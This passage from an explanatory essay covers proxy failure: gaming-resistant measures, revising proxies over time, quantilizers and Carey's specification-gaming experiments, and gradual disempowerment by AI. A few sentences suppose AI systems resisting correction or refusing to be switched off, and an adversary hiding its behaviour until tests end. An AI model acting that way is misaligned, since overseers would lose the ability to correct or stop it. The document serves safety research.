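Since nobody knows which of these views is right, we might try averaging the values they imply. Forethought does this for common-sense utopia, giving three views a probability of one third each. On one view, value has no ceiling, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future. On the other two, value has a ceiling, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia would be roughly as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

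This calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. If we keep the same views and probabilities but make the gap a thousand times as important on the view without a ceiling, because so much more is at stake on that view, common-sense utopia would have only about 0.2% of the best feasible value.

Forethought thinks it is implausible to give the three views equal weight. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, which made the best feasible future enormously better on the view without a ceiling. Someone who always gave the three views equal weight would then have had to care less than a billionth as much as before about any particular good on that view. Forethought prefers methods that give the view without a ceiling more influence, but draws no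 firm conclusion because there is no agreed way to compare the views.

The views agree much more about Bostrom's economy of unconscious programs. Happiness, friendship and the enjoyment of beauty all need someone to experience them, so losing consciousness would reduce all these scores to zero, whether we multiplied or averaged them. A future full of suffering would also be bad on most of the views. They differ far more on the comfortable, output-driven civilisation, which could be anything from a modest disappointment to the loss of nearly everything, depending on the view.

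## Ways to use proxies without losing the goal

Many precautions against a proxy-led future are worth taking even in an ordinary school or company, so we can take them before settling how much such a future would lose. The officials in Hanoi, for example, could have spent an afternoon imagining how somebody might earn a cent for a tail without killing a rat. Manheim calls this exercise *pre-gaming*. It takes little time, but people often do it badly, and banning every trick they think of can also do harm. If a school tells teachers exactly how to divide their hours, they can no longer spend them on whatever would help their pupils most.

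### Better measures

If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's result, art, science and physical education don't affect it. Adding even a rough measure of the time spent on art gives the head teacher a reason to keep it. But extra tests take up lesson time, and they don't help if pupils cheat on all of them.

Combining several measures into one score can also mislead. Manheim cites rankings of American states' schools in which states with diverse populations did worse overall but served every group of pupils better. Suppose pupils from richer families average 70 in one state and 68 in another, while pupils from poorer families average 50 and 48. The first state does better with both groups. But if richer families account for 40% of the first state's pupils and 80% of the second's, the first state's overall average is 58 and the second's is 64. Separate figures for each group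 would prevent this mistake, though they make it harder to decide whom to reward.

Manheim also discusses several ways to make a measure harder to game.

| Procedure | What it requires | How it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the measure secret | People who understand the goal without seeing the measure | They can't aim at the measure alone | They work it out from who gets rewarded, or a manager tells them |
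| Choose the weights afterwards | A judge with no stake in the result | The judge can ignore measures that people have gamed | Feedback comes late, and the judge may play favourites |
| Draw the weights by lot | Several acceptable measures | Gaming any one of them pays less | Rewards seem arbitrary and fit the goal less closely |
| Add colleagues' judgement | Colleagues with time to assess the work | They notice fast but sloppy work | People flatter their assessors or undermine their rivals |
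| Reward only a minimum standard | A sensible threshold | Nobody gains by pushing far beyond it | People stop once they reach it |

Most of these procedures make gaming harder but reduce openness or fairness, which public bodies can't easily give up. Some combinations lessen this problem. For example, an exam board can publish the syllabus but keep each year's questions secret, and a funder can announce in advance that a lottery will set the weights, so that no official can adjust them to favor a friend.

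Limits can also have unexpected effects. When regulators capped the hours that flight crews could work, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible. Manheim thinks some crews may now be more overworked than they were before the cap.

An institution can also keep a measure but stop rewarding people for it. A company might use sales figures to pair struggling staff with successful colleagues, but not to award bonuses. It could also watch for side effects, such as the drop in repeat customers that tends to follow overly aggressive selling. This works only as long as no rewards depend on the measure. The UK introduced a phonics check to find young children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

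Sometimes the best choice is not to measure at all. Manheim cites research on civil servants, some of it from Nigeria, which found that giving them more autonomy worked better than monitoring them closely. But an institution that stops measuring may also stop noticing problems, so he advises looking hard for a better measure first.

A better proxy can also be worth testing on the people it affects. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked Twitter timelines by what users said they wanted, the posts shown were less hostile. The result is useful, but it doesn't show whether people would be better off after a year of using such a feed.

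### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that incomplete proxies can lead to the best outcome if people keep replacing them. A feature's *sensitivity* is roughly how much true value rises for each extra unit of resources spent on it, or (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), where U is true value and C is the cost function. At each review, people identify the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity. The next proxy covers only these two, and the system must leave all other features unchanged.

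Suppose Neth's imaginary society also cares about knowledge. True value is then the sum of happiness (x), beauty (y) and knowledge (z), and the budget is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 28. The society starts with 4 units of happiness, 3 of beauty and 2 of knowledge, which uses the whole budget. Another unit of happiness would use 16 more units of the budget and another unit of knowledge only 4, so the first proxy covers happiness and knowledge.

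| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | Knowledge | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| After trading happiness for knowledge | 3.32 | 3 | 3.32 | 9.64 |
| After trading happiness for beauty | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.32 | 9.66 |
| Best possible | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 9.67 |

Each proxy leaves out one of the three features, yet the society keeps getting closer to the best state. A fixed proxy that left out beauty would have driven beauty to zero.

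Neth objects that people could follow this procedure only if they had little need for proxies. They would have to be able to measure every feature, since any of them might have to enter the proxy at some point. They would also have to know how much each feature adds to true value, and keep features constant even while nobody is rewarding them. This objection seems to rule out using the theorem as step-by-step instructions. Neth still accepts the broader lesson that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent failure. People can often tell that something is badly neglected without measuring it precisely. For example, parents may notice that their children have stopped reading for pleasure without being able to say how much that matters compared with arithmetic.

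In another result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow the system to sacrifice features outside the proxy, provided it doesn't waste the resources this frees up. The proxy covers the features with the highest sensitivity. Each proxy is reliable only near the state people designed it for. If people review the proxy before the world moves too far from that state, true value is certain to rise, although the process may stop before reaching the best state.

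People therefore have to review proxies more often as change speeds up. If a proxy is reliable for changes of up to 1 unit and the world changes by at most half a unit a year, a review every two years is enough. If technology makes the world change four times as fast, they need one every six months. That may be possible for a company's sales targets, but a school can't find out in six months whether its pupils will still be curious at 30. People also have to keep the power to change the proxy, which they might lose if AI systems resist correction.

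The replacement proxy may need to be very accurate. Earlier examples suggested that slightly wrong weights do little damage, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where they do a lot. Suppose a research institute earns 1,000 points for a major discovery and then needs 20 years to rebuild before it can make another, so it averages 50 points a year. To encourage preparation, its funder adds 60 points for each year the institute is ready to attempt a discovery. The bonus is small next to 1,000 points, but an institute that stays ready forever and never attempts a discovery earns 60 points a year, which is more than one that makes discoveries.

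### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers a less demanding rule, in which people choose the best proxy they can think of, pursue it until true value starts to fall, then look for a better one. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, and don't have to measure it.

In Neth's original example, a society that starts at (3, 3) and stops as soon as it has to give up beauty ends up very close to the best possible state. If it notices the decline only when happiness has reached 4.2, true value has already fallen from 6 to about 4.9. So the rule works very well when people notice quickly, but a fairly short delay makes it much less useful.

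Neth admits that people may not notice in time that a proxy is failing, because some of its effects take years to appear. They may also blame the wrong cause. A drought could make life in a country worse even while its economic policy was helping, or a good harvest could hide the damage from a bad policy. Laws and institutions may give people reasons to continue even when they know a proxy is failing, and an AI system might not let them switch it off. The rule can't guarantee an improvement, since some proxies do harm from the start.

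This rule still seems one of the most practical safeguards for ordinary policy. A government could try a new target in a few districts, decide in advance what would count as a bad sign, and set a date on which the target ends unless somebody makes a case for renewing it. That wouldn't reveal slow damage, but it would prevent the target from continuing by default.

### Choosing at random from the good options

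People can also design a system to pursue a proxy less strongly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts with a range of ordinary actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random with probability proportional to the original weights.

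Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and one would cause 1 unit of harm while the others would cause none. Picking a plan at random causes an expected harm of 0.001. If q is 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest scores. If the harmful plan is among them, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being picked, so the expected harm is 0.01. Otherwise, the expected harm is zero. A system that always picked the plan with the highest score would cause the full unit of harm if the harmful plan scored highest.

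The same limit applies however the harm is spread over the plans. A quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is, so

expected harm ≤ (ordinary expected harm) / q = 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01.

This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Lowering q to 0.01 makes the system pursue the proxy harder, but it also raises the limit to 100 times the ordinary harm.

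*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely to be safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might lead straight to the rotten one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) points out that randomness helps only because false scores tend to belong to the options a maximiser prefers. If the errors were scattered at random, choosing at random would not help.

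The guarantee offers little protection when ordinary actions are already dangerous. If what people normally do carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of an existential catastrophe, a tenfold increase could raise it to 1 in 100. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results, and when the same situation comes up repeatedly. The allowed increase in risk can also multiply over a series of choices. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual decisions in a row, which people would make once in a billion attempts. If a quantilizer makes each decision separately with q at 0.1, each can become up to ten times as likely, and the whole sequence up to 1,000 times as likely, or one in a million.

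Quantilizers also offer little protection against people or machines that adapt to them. If someone profits from rotten apples and keeps adding them to the heap, a random choice soon stops being safe. *Embedded Agency* warns that this adversarial failure may not show up during testing, because a clever opponent has reason to wait until the tests are over.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to get out of a valley, but the proxy rewarded it only for moving to the right. In another, a robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy measured how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. For each task, Carey trained quantilizers on people's attempts and compared them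 with a system that imitated all the attempts and one that maximised the proxy.

The quantilizers did better than the maximisers at all three real tasks. The maximising robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. But plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers with the car and the pinball game. Only the hopping robot clearly gained from quantilization, when it learned from the top 1% of attempts. So the experiments support not fully maximising a proxy, but are only weak evidence that a quantilizer is better than copying what people ordinarily do.

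Carey also shows that the theoretical guarantee for quantilizers depends on how the proxy is wrong. The guarantee helps when the proxy overrates some actions. If the proxy can greatly underrate actions, either imitation or full maximisation offers a better guarantee. Pinball was the only one of the three tasks that met the condition for Taylor's guarantee, but quantilizers did best on a different task.

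### The cost of holding back

A company that limits how hard it optimizes for a proxy will usually score lower on it than one that doesn't. If the scores of 1,000 plans follow a normal distribution, the top 10% average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best plan is typically about 3.2 above it. A company that picks at random from the top 10% therefore gets, on average, little more than half the advantage over an average plan that a rival gets by taking the best. If investors reward the score, the rival grows faster, even if it does more damage.

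Kulveit and colleagues expect the same difficulty with limits on AI. They discuss laws requiring human oversight of important decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning property, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. The more value is lost to such rules, the more companies gain by evading them. If only some countries adopt the rules, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think these limits will mostly gain time, and that they will depend on international agreement to succeed.

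Restraint is easier when it requires little sacrifice or everyone makes the same sacrifice. A funding lottery applies to every laboratory seeking money from the same funder, so no applicant falls behind the others by accepting it. Voluntary restraint is least likely to continue when one competitor can gain a lasting lead by abandoning it, and mistakes could also be hardest to undo in that situation.

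### Keeping the goal in mind

All these procedures depend on people who still care about the goal. Nguyen's remedy for value capture is *reflective control*, which means regularly judging proxies by one's fuller values. The hard part is keeping this up. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit to be healthier or happier, and found years later that they had forgotten that aim. A person could set a date to review whether the step target still helps, much as a government could set a date to review a policy.

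Groups can adapt their values too. Nguyen borrows an example from the writer Jane Jacobs, who observed that people in crowded cities learn to protect one another's privacy by avoiding unnecessary eye contact and staying out of strangers' conversations. In a village, the same behaviour might seem cold. A national friendliness score would suit one place better than the other, so people in both would be wise to keep their own standard.

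Some aims need a common standard, so Nguyen proposes *value federalism*. People would pursue some values together on the largest scale, others in smaller communities and others alone, much as a federal country makes some laws nationally and others locally. He wants to keep the large-scale values from displacing the rest, and he sees little to gain from a shared standard for music, fitness or family life.

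Education shows how hard this is to maintain. A teacher could write comments suited to each pupil's plans, with different advice for a future nurse and a future journalist. Early grading systems in America varied from school to school and had low stakes. Standard grades spread because administrators and employers wanted to compare pupils from different places, as they still do. A school that gave only written comments would help its pupils in some ways but might make it harder for them to get into university.

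Local control doesn't always protect what matters. A town may neglect some of its children for reasons everyone there accepts, and a national test can expose the neglect. So it seems better to have several institutions that judge by different standards and can criticise one another than to hand every decision to the smallest group. This variety also preserves examples of other ways to live, which people would need if they came to regret a proxy that most of society had adopted.

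### Deliberating before irreversible choices

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection* before humanity makes irreversible decisions. In Ord's version, described in *The Precipice*, humanity first reduces existential risk to a low level, then takes as much time as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then makes choices that would settle its long-term course. This would guard against proxy failure by giving people time to discover what their measures had missed while other options were still open.

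A long reflection requires everyone to wait, including those who expect to gain by acting first. Critics such as Robin Hanson object that this would take something close to a world government, and that such a government might never give up its power. The reflection could then cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. It would also achieve little if the participants had already come to value the proxies, or if the organisers judged its progress by something easy to count, such as how many people agreed.

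A less demanding approach is to protect the conditions for good decisions without pausing everything else. In later work for Forethought, MacAskill suggests aiming for *viatopia*, a condition from which society would probably reach a very good future, even though nobody can yet describe that future. Society wouldn't have to choose a final goal now, but people would still need a way to tell whether they had reached viatopia, and any sign they relied on could become a proxy too.

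### The lack of a complete plan

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have. Governments could track AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much of the most popular news and entertainment people create. They could also track how complicated laws have become, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them. These figures would be most useful as warnings. If governments rewarded companies for keeping people involved in decisions, companies might hire staff to approve whatever the AI recommended.

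Using one institution to protect people from another can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, payments funded by a tax on AI companies could replace people's lost wages but would leave them dependent on the state's goodwill. Giving voters more direct power might help, but if AI has already changed what voters value, those changed values would also have more influence over the state.

Kulveit and colleagues propose research on all these questions, as well as faster democratic processes and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. But they emphasise that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They also think that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough, because a company's AI could follow its instructions perfectly while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want.
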